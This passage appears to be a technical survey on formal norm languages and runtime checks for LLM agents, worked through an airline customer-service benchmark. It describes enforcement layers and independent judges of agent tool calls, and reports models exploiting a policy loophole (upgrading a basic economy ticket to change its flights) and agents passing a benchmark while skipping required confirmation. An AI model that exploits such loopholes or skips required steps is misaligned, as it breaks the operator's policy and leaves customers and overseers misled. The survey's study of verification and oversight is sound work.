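# Formal norm languages for verifiable and accountable LLM agents with natural language interfaces

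## Norms, norm languages and LLM agents

A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do. The agent may be able to break it. Laws, contracts and company policies consist largely of norms, nearly all written in ordinary language. A norm language expresses norms in a notation with a defined grammar and meaning, so that a program can work out whether a norm applies and whether someone has broken it. Computer scientists designed many such notations for software agents that they programmed rule by rule. Newer agents run on large language models (LLMs) and take their instructions, including norms, in plain English. The usual reasons given for still using a formal notation are that it lets outsiders check the agent (verifiability) and that someone has to answer for what the agent does (accountability).

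### An airline agent and three norms

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, usually by calling software tools. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes the model as a reasoning engine that selects and orders the steps. Customer service is a common test case. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which an agent serves a customer played by a second language model. In the airline version, the agent can call thirteen functions, six of which change the records. Its standing instructions, called the system prompt, contain the airline's policy as text.

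At each turn the model produces either a message to the customer or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments. To move someone to a later flight, for instance, it outputs a call to `update_reservation_flights` with the reservation number and the new flights. The surrounding program runs the function and returns the result to the model. The function is ordinary code that does the same thing every time, but the model that decides whether to call it may respond differently to the same text. The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, calls and results in one run.

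Three norms for this agent serve as the running example:

- N1: Basic economy flights cannot be modified.
- N2: The customer must explicitly confirm before the agent changes a booking.
- N3: The airline must pay an approved refund within seven days. If it does not, the case goes to a human supervisor.

N1 is the benchmark's exact wording. N2 shortens a clause requiring the agent to list the details of a change and "obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed". N3 is invented for illustration. The original policy has only a line about refunds arriving in 5 to 7 business days, with no supervisor and no consequence for lateness.

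### Obligations, prohibitions, permissions and what counts as what

Logicians write O(A) for an obligation to do A, F(A) for a prohibition on A and P(A) for a permission. One operator is enough to define the others. F(A) means O(not A), and P(A) holds whenever O(not A) does not. N1 is a prohibition with a condition, F(change the flights) if the ticket is basic economy. N3 begins with an obligation that has a deadline, and its second sentence is a contrary-to-duty norm, a norm for what must happen after a violation. N2 is better read as a prohibition on changing a booking without confirmation than as an obligation, because a plain O(confirm) would oblige customers to confirm even when nobody proposes a change. The airline policy also contains permissions. For example, every customer, including those in basic economy, may change cabin as long as the flights stay the same.

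All of these are regulative norms, which govern conduct. They depend on constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on norms for learning agents, gives constitutive norms the form "in context Y, A counts as B". In its shoplifting example, taking an item and leaving without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the store's manager. In an example from *Social rules for agent systems* (2020), pressing the "buy" button in a web shop counts as accepting the terms of sale. The dissertation *Governing Governance* (2017) adopts the view of the logicians Jones and Sergot that such definitions make up most of a legal system, with regulative norms second in number.

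The airline needs constitutive norms to settle whether "fine, whatever" counts as explicit confirmation, and whether a refund counts as paid when the airline sends the money or when the bank credits it. Under N3, the choice between those two times could determine whether a supervisor gets the case. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) defines a normative system as a triple ⟨C, R, >⟩, where C is a set of constitutive norms, R is a set of regulative norms, and > is a priority relation that determines which norm prevails when two conflict.

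### Why a norm can be broken

The benchmark's software contains hard constraints as well as norms. If the agent submits a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, the function returns an error and no money moves. The software does not enforce N1 in this way. The policy warns that "the API does not check these for the agent", the API being the interface through which the agent reaches the booking system. A call that changes a basic economy flight therefore goes through. The model can break N1, and the violation must then be found and dealt with.

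Some authors treat violability as part of the concept of a norm. Singh (2025), in *Norms and Organizations*, a set of university lecture slides, defines a norm as a legitimate expectation that one party has of another, and adds that it "must be violable". His example is a car insurer that wants to approve any replacement part above $500. The insurer can have software block such orders until it approves them, or it can state the requirement as a norm that binds the mechanic towards the insurer and accept that a mechanic may sometimes order first. The software would hold up an urgent repair. Under the norm, the mechanic could order the part immediately, but some mechanics would also skip approval without a good excuse.

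Other authors use "norm" more widely, to include rules that the system makes impossible to violate. This wider usage is more practical, because an airline could enforce the same norm, N1, either by blocking the call (regimentation) or by letting it through, detecting it and attaching a consequence (sanctioning). N3 leaves less choice, because a program can block a function call but cannot guarantee that a payment arrives on time.

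### Formal meaning and three separate checks

A language is formal when its meaning does not depend on who reads it. A grammar fixes which strings are well-formed, and a semantics assigns to each well-formed formula the set of situations or behaviours in which it holds. Two correct programs given the same formula and the same facts therefore reach the same verdict. Formal notations differ widely in what they can express, but N1 needs very little expressive power. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, attaches a rule named `cabin_is_basic_economy` to the function `update_reservation_flights`. The word "modified" no longer appears, and the choice of which function to guard now determines how it is interpreted.

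Verifiability means that someone other than the agent can check a norm set for defects and check behaviour against it. In practice it covers three checks, and passing one is no evidence of passing the others.

One check concerns the norm set by itself. Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a legislator who is drafting traffic rules and wants to know whether they could require a driver to grant and deny the right of way at once (a conflict), or whether the speed limit fails to cover motorcycles (a gap). If the airline added a norm that the agent must rebook every passenger whose flight it cancels, that norm would conflict with N1 for basic economy passengers. Searching for plain logical contradictions does not find every such problem. Alechina and colleagues give the example of one norm that forbids crossing a red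 light and another that forbids it but lets the driver make amends by paying a fine. Whether these two norms conflict depends on what the fine is supposed to achieve.

A norm set without defects can still fail to match its natural language source. Comparing the two is a separate check and is harder to automate. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) treats the meaning of the source text as the set of behaviours that its user intends. A formula is a correct formalisation if it is sound (it admits only intended behaviours) and complete (it admits all of them). No program can make this comparison unaided, because only the user knows which behaviours are intended.

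N1 shows how much can depend on this. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a test customer, Ivan Rossi, who holds a basic economy ticket, wants a nonstop flight on the same day and would pay for an upgrade to economy if necessary. The policy forbids changing basic economy flights but allows cabin changes. All three models in the study identified the option of upgrading first and then changing the flight. GPT-5 and a Mistral model treated this as permitted, while Kimi-K2-Thinking treated the restriction as still in force and declined the request.

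The disagreement is about a constitutive norm, namely whether an upgraded booking still counts as basic economy. One formal version of N1 could test the cabin at the time of the change, and another could test the cabin at purchase. Both are well-formed and consistent. If the airline meant the cabin at purchase, the first version is unsound because it allows Rossi's change. If the airline meant the cabin at the time of the change, the second is incomplete because it blocks a change that the airline wanted to allow. The policy's wording does not settle which cabin is meant, so someone at the airline has to decide.

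LLM translations into formal languages are often well-formed but wrong. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations into a planning language had the right meaning. They give the lowest certainty rating to seven of their review's nine main claims, so these figures are better read as a warning than as an estimate of accuracy on airline policies.

The remaining check is whether behaviour complies with the norms. Dantas and colleagues write this as π ⊨ φ, meaning that the sequence of actions π satisfies the formula φ. The check can take place before, during or after the run, but it needs the right record. τ-bench marks a run as successful if the database ends in the expected state and the customer has received the necessary information. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent that skips the confirmation can still pass. Checking N2 therefore requires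 the trace, because the final state of a booking doesn't show whether the norm was kept.

Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another, who can judge that conduct and impose consequences. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) call the party that gives the account the accountor and the party that demands it the accountee. They describe an exchange that begins with the account, moves to debate and ends in judgment. Checks can supply evidence for this exchange but cannot make it happen. For example, a complete and accurate record of a late refund is of little use to a customer if nobody at the airline has to respond to it.

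### From deontic logic to the system prompt

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Ernst Mally published the first formal system in 1926, but interest in it ended after Karl Menger showed that in it "A ought to be the case" is equivalent to "A is the case". Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 paper gave the field its first plausible system, modelled on the logic of possibility and necessity. Of the puzzles that soon followed, Roderick Chisholm's matters most for N3. In it, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours; if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming; if he does not go, he ought not to tell them; and he does not go. These four statements make sense together in English, but von Wright's system cannot express them so that they are both consistent and independent of one another. Norms about what to do after a violation have been hard to formalise ever since.

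Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs interact, then implemented norms in software. In normative multi-agent systems, the norms are external to the agents, whose designers may have their own goals. Alechina and colleagues survey the resulting tools. OPERA attaches norms to roles, so an agent that takes on a role also takes on its duties. INSTAL uses counts-as rules to turn events into institutional facts, and a deviation from a norm produces a violation. ISLANDER comes from work on electronic institutions, which are software environments that agents enter in fixed roles and where they move through prescribed scenes. Agents in these environments cannot violate norms. Several of the languages came with automatic conflict detection, but their developers had tried the checking tools only on small case studies.

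Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare these classic systems with LLM-based ones. A classic norm might read O(agent_A, pay_fee) if agent_A enters the park. Either special enforcer agents watch for violations and impose fines or exclusion, or the agents sanction each other. In LLM-based systems, the norms are in the system prompt and in the model's training, through which developers have already steered it away from harmful or uncooperative output. Enforcement is mostly self-correction. For example, when asked for private data, the model reasons that its instructions require respect for privacy, and declines. They describe the LLM-based systems as more flexible but less predictable, and concede that nobody can really know what "harm" or "privacy" means inside such a model.

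It is a reflection paper and reports no measurements. It overstates the contrast when it likens classic norms to the laws of physics in a simulated world. That description fits ISLANDER, but not INSTAL or the fines that Bădică and colleagues themselves describe, because fines are for violations and laws of physics can't be violated.

N1 and N2 are examples of the shift they describe. In τ-bench both are prompt-only norms, meaning that they appear in the model's instructions and nothing outside the model enforces them. Such norms do have an effect. When Yao and colleagues deleted the airline policy from the prompt, the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, while the share for the weaker GPT-3.5 fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%. Newer models have long since replaced both, and the score counts completed tasks, not violations. The experiment therefore shows that a capable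 model uses the policy text, but not how reliably it obeys it. Sometimes the system that checks for violations also relies on a prompt. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), a language model receives the norms and an agent's recent actions as text and answers 1 for a clear violation or 0 for none.

Explicit norms still appear in the research. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) proposes giving LLM agents on programming teams obligations and permissions in deontic form, such as an obligation to scan code for security holes before checking it in. A separate component in each agent would test the model's output against these norms. Bădică and colleagues expect a similar combination of formally stated principles and a model that reads context.

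## Deciding which norms need a formal version

A norm is worth formalising only if the formal version does something the English can't. Someone has to write the formula, compare it with the English and update it whenever the policy changes, and the agent reads the English version in its prompt regardless.

### What a formal version adds

The most common argument for formalizing a norm is that the formal version gives the same verdict each time it is applied to the same case, whereas a language model can judge that case differently on two runs. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents check rules by reasoning about them in English, but it concedes that its own system's verdicts can vary in this way. It recommends adding a deterministic layer where an application needs absolute determinism.

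A formal norm guarantees only the step from facts to verdict. If a language model decides whether "fine, whatever" counts as confirmation, its answer can differ between runs, and the verdict on N2 will differ with it. Formal text that looks like English carries a separate risk. Controlled natural languages, which are restricted forms of English with a fixed grammar and a formal meaning, appeal to people who want managers to be able to read the rules. *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications* (2023) warns that a designer can easily define such a language so that the natural and formal readings "silently diverge". The program then consistently gives a verdict that the manager doesn't expect.

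People can also check a formal norm for conflicts before relying on it, whereas the defects of a prompt-only norm tend to show up during use. Writing the formula is useful in itself, because the author has to settle questions such as which cabin counts for N1. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called formal texts "an amazingly effective tool for ruling out all sorts of nonsense". An airline would keep some of this benefit even if it discarded the formula and used what it had learned to correct the English wording.

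Another reason to formalize a norm is to keep the judge independent of the agent. When the same model chooses an action and decides whether the norms allow it, one misreading of the situation can make both decisions wrong. A program that evaluates a formula on the booking record does not rely on the model's reading. A second language model could also act as a separate judge, without a formal notation, but it may make similar mistakes if its training was similar, and outsiders would have to trust it as well.

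Operators also replace their models often, and a prompt-only norm can then change its practical meaning without anyone editing it. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked six models whether sentences describing everyday duties expressed an obligation. GPT-4o recognised an obligation in 6% of the sentences that had no word such as "must", and Llama-3.1-8B in 98%. A formula keeps its meaning when the operator changes the model, so the airline can count attempted violations by the same standard even if the new agent attempts more of them.

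Finally, a formal norm gives parties a common definition even if they do not use the same model. An airline, a travel agency whose own agent books through the airline, and a regulator may use different models or none. If they agree on a formal N3, they agree on what counts as a late refund, although they still have to agree on the facts, such as whose records determine the date of payment. This reason matters little for norms used only within the company.

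### The specificity crossover

*Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues more generally for formal languages. It disputes the idea that plain language will replace programming languages, which it illustrates with a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the new programming language is called "Human". Its main result, the specificity crossover theorem, compares the lengths of two descriptions.

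A user has an output Y in mind, such as an image or a program. The user can write Y out in a formal language, or can describe the task in English and let a model generate an output Ŷ. The theorem uses four quantities, all in bits:

- H(Y), the entropy of Y, is the average number of bits needed to identify the output among all those possible in the domain.
- σ, the task specificity, is the least information that Ŷ must carry about Y to be acceptable with high probability. If any output will do, σ is 0. If only the exact output will do, σ equals H(Y).
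- Δ_trans, the translation gap, is the extra cost of English for this domain, which arises because English has to serve every other subject too. Formally, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the natural language distribution from the domain's own.
- R_formal, the redundancy, is the number of bits that the formal language uses beyond H(Y).

A formal description specifies the whole output whether or not the user cares about every detail, so it costs H(Y) + R_formal. An English description can leave things out, and it costs at least σ + Δ_trans. The two costs are equal at

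σ* = H(Y) + R_formal − Δ_trans

English can be the shorter description only when a task's specificity is below σ*. If H(Y) is 100 bits, the redundancy 10 and the translation gap 30, then σ* is 80 and the formal description always takes 110 bits. A task with a specificity of 50 might take only 80 bits in English, while one with a specificity of 90 takes at least 120.

The theorem assumes that shorter descriptions are better and that the user gets a valid result after describing the task once. In practice, rounds of correction would make the English description longer. The calculation leaves out the effort of learning a formal language, which Wagner and colleagues accept may raise the threshold. The formal language must also waste fewer bits than the translation gap adds, because otherwise σ* is at least H(Y) and English stays competitive up to full specification. The proof also has a flaw,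 because it adds the whole translation gap even to a request for which any output will do, when an empty description would be enough. It is therefore more certain that a crossover exists near full specification than exactly where it lies.

Wagner and colleagues use images to support the argument. There are 2^1,500,000 possible colour pictures of 250 by 250 pixels, so specifying one with a 32-character alphabet takes about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel. They also cite a study in which users of the image generator Midjourney wrote increasingly long and complex prompts as they tried to get the picture they wanted.

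Little of this applies directly to norms. The theorem is about producing one output, while a norm rules out some behaviours and leaves the rest open. N1 takes six words in English, and a formal version is unlikely to be much shorter. Length hardly matters when someone writes a norm once and the agent applies it to thousands of bookings. The main reason to formalise a norm is to help two readers reach the same verdict, which the theorem doesn't address.

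Wagner and colleagues distinguish two kinds of underspecification. In indifferent underspecification, the speaker accepts any reading, as in "use any reasonable color scheme". In pragmatic underspecification, the speaker has a preference or wants the listener to exercise good judgement, and a wrong guess is a failure. An airline can ask of each vague phrase in its policy whether it would mind if the agent read it differently. It probably would not mind how the agent phrases a greeting, but it would mind which cabin counts for N1. Wagner and colleagues also point out that a description can use formal language for some parts and natural language for others, and so can a norm.

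### The case for leaving norms in natural language

Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024), in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, give reasons against formalising norms in multi-agent systems (MASs). They describe traditional symbolic reasoning as brittle and limited to particular environments. Programmers usually give classic agents their norms in advance, which is unrealistic in open systems where norms change, and some norms are too nuanced to model formally. The people in these systems also discuss norms in ordinary language.

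Their example is a household robot looking after a child under three who asks for a large pair of scissors to cut paper. The robot has some generic norms but no information about how they apply to scissors. It queries a language model trained on childcare scenarios and gets the result that fetching the scissors would break two norms. It then queries the model for an alternative, which is to get the mother's consent and fetch safety scissors instead. The robot stores the more specific norms for later use. A formal norm set would have needed an entry for scissors, or a definition of dangerous objects that someone had extended to include them.

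This is a vision paper, so the scenario illustrates the idea but does not test it. Savarimuthu and colleagues list obstacles including hallucination, the cost of training, and the shortage of data on particular domains and cultures. They expected rapid progress on most of these.

Terms such as "reasonable" are harder to formalize. Suppose the airline lets the agent waive a fee for customers with a reasonable excuse. A formal version can list the accepted excuses (illness, bereavement, a missed connection), but the list will miss some reasonable ones, such as a flooded house. It can instead use a predicate `reasonable_excuse`, but this leaves the difficult part, deciding when the predicate is true, to someone else. A language model that reads the customer's explanation can at least take the flood into account.

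A formal version may also have unintended consequences. Park and colleagues recall Ross's paradox, a puzzle from 1944. In standard deontic logic, an obligation to pay tax implies an obligation to pay tax or rob a bank. By the same inference, an airline that must refund a customer must either refund the customer or cancel their next flight. This is harmless in a program that only checks whether the refund went out, but an agent that chose its actions from a list of derived obligations could cancel the flight instead of paying the refund.

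Bandara and colleagues rely most on the model's own reasoning. Before each consequential action, their agent states what it intends to do, retrieves the rules that apply, and reasons in writing about whether the action complies. It then proceeds, corrects itself or refers the decision to a human. The rules are organized into four layers, which cover all agents, one workflow, one agent and temporary situations. When rules conflict, the one in the higher layer applies. Each rule includes its reason, on the theory that this helps the agent apply the rule to cases its author did not foresee.

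The test covered four supermarket supply chain scenarios, with ten differently phrased inputs for each. The agent decided correctly in 38 of 40 runs, averaging 0.65 seconds per action. One of the two errors involved a $45,000 order under a rule that sends orders above $10,000 to a human. Ordinary code can apply this rule by comparing two numbers. In both errors, the agent retrieved the right rules and described the problem correctly but still reached the wrong decision, which is the kind of failure an independent judge is meant to catch.

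Bandara and colleagues conclude that reasoning about rules produces more consistent compliance than external enforcement, but they never tested an external enforcer. Their evidence that the agent can generalise is also weak. In their scenario, the agent intended to contact a supplier missing from the verified registry, which the rule already forbade, so a simple lookup would have caught it. But the lookup would not have found a verified supplier for the same task, as the agent did. This suggests using a formal check to decide whether an action may go ahead, and the language model to find an alternative when it may not.

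### Tests of normative reasoning in language models

How much an airline can leave to the model depends partly on how well models understand norms. Three recent studies test this understanding, which differs from obeying norms while working on a task.

Park and colleagues added a modal expression ("must", "ought to", "should" or "have to") to 445 items from each of several datasets, including one of duties and one of commonsense situations that involve no obligation. They then asked each model whether the sentence was deontic, meaning that it expressed an obligation. On the commonsense items, the added words raised GPT-4o's share of positive answers from 2% to 98%. The smallest rise among the six models in their main comparison was Llama-3.1-8B's, from 0% to 54%. Adding "must not" had much the same effect. People reacted to these words too, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average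 human rating of commonsense items rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

Some of this effect probably comes from the question, since a linguist might well call "you must take an umbrella" deontic even though nobody has a real duty to carry one. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether the sentence mandated compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and two other models gave almost no positive answers on the commonsense items, with or without modal words. Other models remained biased. Four worked examples and an instruction to reason reduced the average share of positive answers on the commonsense items with modal words from 88% to 28%. In 110 scenarios where someone could not meet an obligation, modal words made little difference to whether the models thought it still applied. The bias therefore seems to affect how models classify a sentence more than how they reason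 about a case. It is still a reason to word prompts carefully. For example, the original airline policy's line about refunds contains no "must", so a model might read it as information rather than a duty.

*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab et al., 2026) tests whether models use norms to work out what a speaker means. For example, someone asks for a mug in a kitchen that has one clean mug and two with leftover coffee. If they want a drink, the norm of serving with clean items points to the clean mug. If they are cleaning up, they mean one of the used mugs. The researchers showed 120 such scenes to 210 people, kept the 51 in which the expected object came first or tied for first, and generated 9,000 variations from templates. They ran twelve models under three conditions.

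| Information in the prompt | GPT-4.1 | Average of twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the scene | 57.0% | 45.0% |
| Description and a formal version of the scene | 59.6% | 43.6% |
| Both, plus a list of the norms | 99.6% | 70.5% |

Listing the norms made a much larger difference than formalising the scene, which made almost none on average. Abrams and colleagues did not test a formal version of the norms. The result mainly gives an airline a reason to write down its norms in full, in whatever language, because even a capable model may not guess them. It also counts somewhat against formalising them, since GPT-4.1 applied the listed norms almost perfectly without a separate program to evaluate them. But the list was short, and an airline policy has many more exceptions. The "correct" answers were also less certain than the scores make them look, since only 31% to 65% of the human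 responses, depending on the norm, picked the expected object and nothing else.

In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) tested five models on 30 short stories and 30 comic strips about five familiar norms, such as knocking before entering and not littering. Each norm had six variants, in which a character kept or broke it and bystanders praised, advised, scolded or did nothing. The models answered eight questions about each story or comic, such as whether someone had violated the norm and whether anyone had scolded the violator. They averaged 95.33% on the stories and 83.58% on the comics. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% on the stories, or three wrong answers out of 240.

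Models did worst when a character punished bystanders for failing to punish a violator, with a median accuracy of 75% across text and images. The airline equivalent would be a penalty for a supervisor who ignores a late refund. Models scored high on the other variants, but the stories were simple and written by GPT-4o itself, and most of the questions were yes-or-no.

The newest models in these three studies date from spring 2025, so the studies' error rates are probably too high for the models of late 2026. Better models weaken the case for formalising a norm where that case rests on models misreading the policy. Small error rates can still matter at scale. If 99.6% accuracy carried over to a million bookings a year, the agent would misjudge 4,000 of them. Better models help less with questions the policy leaves open. The models that disagreed over Ivan Rossi's upgrade all understood the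 English, and a better model could at most notice the ambiguity and ask the airline what it meant. A better model would also still be judging its own conduct, and the customer could not check its verdict.

### A decision procedure

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about each norm:

- Stakes: how much harm does a violation do, and can anyone undo it?
- Observability: do the facts that the norm depends on appear in a record that a program can read, such as the booking database, the trace or a payment system?
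- Determinacy: would competent employees who had the same facts reach the same verdict?
- Likelihood of dispute: is a customer, a business partner or a regulator likely to contest the verdict?

An airline should formalise a norm if a program can observe the relevant facts, employees would agree on the verdict, and either the stakes or the likelihood of dispute is high. If employees disagree because the policy is unfinished, the airline should finish it first. If they disagree because the norm calls for judgement, the airline can formalise the exact part and leave the rest to a person or a model. The norm can stay in English if both the stakes and the likelihood of dispute are low.

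| Norm | Stakes | Observability | Determinacy | Likelihood of dispute | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 (basic economy) | Medium | High | High once the airline says which cabin counts | High | Formalise |
| N2 (confirmation) | High | Partial | High for "yes", low for "fine, whatever" | High | Split |
| N3 (refund) | High | High, but outside the trace | High once the airline defines "paid" | High | Formalise |
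| "Be courteous" | Low | Partial | Low | Low | Leave in English |

N1 is the easiest case, because the cabin is a field in the reservation. The formal version must still allow a change of cabin on the same flights. If one function changes both flights and cabins, the check has to compare the old flights with the new ones, because blocking every call would also block the cabin changes that the policy permits.

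The exact part of N2 is that no change may go ahead unless the customer has confirmed those particular details. Whether a given reply counts as confirmation is a matter of interpretation. The airline could have a language model interpret the reply, but the verdict would be only as reliable as that interpretation. It could instead have the customer press a button to confirm, which would record the confirmation and remove most of the difficulty.

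To formalize N3, the airline has to define "paid" and say whether the seven days are calendar or business days and when they start. The conversation with the agent ends long before the deadline, so the program has to read the payment system. N3's second sentence needs a formal version as much as the first, because a dispute is most likely once a refund is already late.

"Be courteous" should stay in natural language. A formal version could require a greeting and ban a list of words, but an agent could satisfy both conditions and still be rude. An agent could also violate the ban just by quoting a customer's complaint back to them. Employees who reviewed the transcripts would disagree about some of them, but the airline can tolerate that. The norm belongs in the prompt, perhaps with a reason attached, as Bandara and colleagues advise based on research on people; they did not test the advice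 separately on agents. If customers began to claim compensation for rudeness, the stakes would rise but the norm would be no more precise, so the airline would do better to have people review the transcripts than to formalize the norm.

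## Choosing a norm language

The airline now needs a notation for N1, N3 and the exact part of N2. *Testing Modelling Fitness of Normative Specification Languages for LLMs* (Sileno and Marino) lists thirteen languages for norms or contracts from the last decade, excluding general-purpose logics. Almost any of them can express N1, which depends only on the booking and the proposed change. N2 also depends on what the customer said earlier. N3 is the hardest to express because its deadline falls after the conversation ends, and a second duty begins only if the airline misses that deadline.

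### Languages that decide one request at a time

Many companies already use authorization languages to control which person or program may do what. One of them is Cedar, which Amazon released as open source in 2023. A Cedar request consists of a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context, which holds any other facts. A fact is a statement about the state of the system on which a program evaluates a norm. N1 could look like this:

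```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"update_reservation_flights", resource)
when { resource.cabin == "basic_economy" && context.flights_differ };
```

The first line applies the policy to every call to the flight update function, by anyone and for any booking. `==` tests whether two values are equal, and `&&` means "and". The fact `flights_differ` is true if the new flights differ from the old ones, so cabin changes remain possible. A matching `forbid` overrides every `permit`. Cedar also denies any request that no `permit` policy covers, so the airline would need a general `permit` policy as well.

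N2 has the same form, with `unless { context.details_confirmed }` in place of the `when` clause. Another program has to read the trace and supply the fact `details_confirmed`.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language designed for LLM agents. Its rules have a trigger, a list of conditions to check, and a response. This is N2:

```
rule @n2_confirmation
trigger update_reservation_flights
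check
  !details_confirmed
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

`!` means "not". Just before the agent runs the function, the program evaluates every condition under `check`. If all of them are true, the agent is breaking the rule and the program carries out the response. `user_inspection` pauses the agent and asks the user whether to proceed, which obtains the missing confirmation. For N1, the conditions would be `is_basic_economy` and `flights_differ`. `llm_self_examine` is probably a better response for N1 than `stop`, because it tells the model about the violation and has it plan a different action, while `stop` would end the agent's run in the middle of a conversation.

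The conditions in AgentSpec's rules are Python functions written by a person or a language model, and AgentSpec's formal semantics does not guarantee that they return the right answer. In one category of Wang and colleagues' test on a programming agent, the rules flagged all 24 programs that the agent tried to run. The researchers inspected the programs, judged them all harmless and let them run.

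Neither language can state N3. Cedar returns "allow" or "deny" when someone makes a request, and a refund that nobody sends generates no request. AgentSpec's general triggers are an upcoming action, a change of state and the end of the agent's task, which all occur while the agent is running. Designers can add their own triggers, so the airline could define an event `refund_overdue` and attach a rule that notifies a supervisor. However, the seven-day deadline would then be in the ordinary code that raises the event, so anyone checking the formal rule would not see it.

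### Formulas about a whole trace

A formula of temporal logic is true or false of a whole sequence of states, so it can refer to what happened earlier or later. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds three main symbols to ordinary logic: □ (always), ○ (at the next step) and ◇ (sooner or later). The ordinary symbols are ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then). N1 becomes

□(basic_economy → ○¬done(change_flights))

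which means that whenever the ticket is basic economy, the next action is not a change of flights.

van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, use LTL for agents that take on new norms while running. One of their examples is a rescue robot that must message the other robots before it leaves a room. N2 follows the same pattern:

□(proposed → (done(confirm) before done(change)))

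To let a program check such a formula one step at a time, they rewrite it as four rules with an extra symbol w, for "waiting":

- proposed ⇒ ¬done(change)
- proposed ⇒ w ∨ done(confirm)
- w ⇒ ○¬done(change)
- w ⇒ ○(w ∨ done(confirm))

After the agent proposes a change, w is true until the customer confirms it. While w is true, the agent may not make the change at the next step. If the customer never confirms, w stays true forever and nobody has broken a rule, which is the right result for a prohibition. The program needs to store only w, not the conversation.

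A simple symbol such as `confirm`, however, does not record the details of what was confirmed. If the customer confirms a 9 a.m. flight and the agent books an 11 a.m. flight, the formula is still true. The airline would need a separate symbol for each possible change, or a richer logic with variables.

N3 causes more trouble. The formula □(approved → ◇paid) requires payment sooner or later, and no record can ever show a violation, because the airline might still pay tomorrow. LTL counts steps, not days. Metric temporal logics add time limits, so the two sentences of N3 could become

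□(approved → ◇≤7d paid)

□((approved ∧ ¬◇≤7d paid) → ◇≤8d escalated)

where the eighth day is an addition, because N3 sets no time limit for involving the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor gets the case on day eight and the airline pays on day nine. The first formula is false and the second is true. A program that joins them with "and" reports a violation, but it would report the same if no supervisor had ever heard of the case. If the airline joins the duties with "or" instead, the run counts as compliant, and so would a run in which the airline escalated every refund and paid none. It has to evaluate the formulas separately and record somewhere else that one describes the remedy for breaking the other.

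van Riemsdijk and colleagues leave such norms out of their framework. They also leave out ◇, which allows a program to check each step without waiting for later ones.

### Rules with deadlines

SLEEC is a language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, with rules of the form "when trigger then response". In an example from *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a smoke alarm requires a call to the emergency services within 300 seconds. N3 fits this form well:

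```
when RefundApproved then RefundPaid within 7 days
  otherwise SupervisorNotified within 1 day
```

Capitalised names stand for events. The word `otherwise` introduces a fallback with its own time limit. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of examining a patient within 30 minutes, otherwise visiting the patient within 5 minutes. The 5 minutes begin when the 30 run out. The supervisor must therefore hear of the refund by the end of day eight. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines a standardised version of SLEEC in which a missing time limit means zero. So the airline can't omit "within 1 day", because the notification would then be due at the moment the refund became late.

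The fallback is another way to satisfy the rule. If the refund is late but a supervisor has been notified, the run complies, and the rule no longer requires the airline to pay. A contrary-to-duty norm, as van der Torre and Tan describe it, instead presupposes a violation. To treat lateness as a violation, the airline would need another rule with the same deadline and no fallback. It would also need a rule about paying after escalation.

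N1 and N2 are more awkward to express in SLEEC, because each rule constrains what happens after its trigger and a prohibition also has a time limit. N1 could be written as `when FlightChangeRequested and basicEconomy then not FlightsChanged within 1 day`. The lower-case `basicEconomy` is a measure, a value the system can read. The rule does not prevent a change two days later unless a new request triggers it again. N2 needs a measure such as `detailsConfirmed`, which another program must keep up to date.

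SLEEC rules can also contain exceptions, introduced by "unless". In a much-used example, a care robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. Earlier formalisations treated "unless" as an inclusive "or". Read literally, "open the curtains or the user is undressed" doesn't forbid opening them when the user is undressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) therefore replaces the word with a chain of "if", "else if" and "else". *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) compiles the same example into a formula that can be simplified to

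(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

Here a means the user asks, d means the user is dressed, and h means the user is highly distressed. The robot's duties are o (open the curtains), n (do not open them) and s (say why). Each combination of conditions has its own clause, so nobody has to guess which exception takes precedence.

The same work also runs the rule in Prolog and Answer Set Programming, two languages in which a program derives conclusions from facts. Datalog is a simpler relative, and evaluation of a basic Datalog program always finishes. If the airline numbers the days, N3 becomes

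```
paid_in_time(R) :- approved(R, A), paid(R, P), P <= A + 7.
violated(n3, R) :- approved(R, A), today(D), D > A + 7, not paid_in_time(R).
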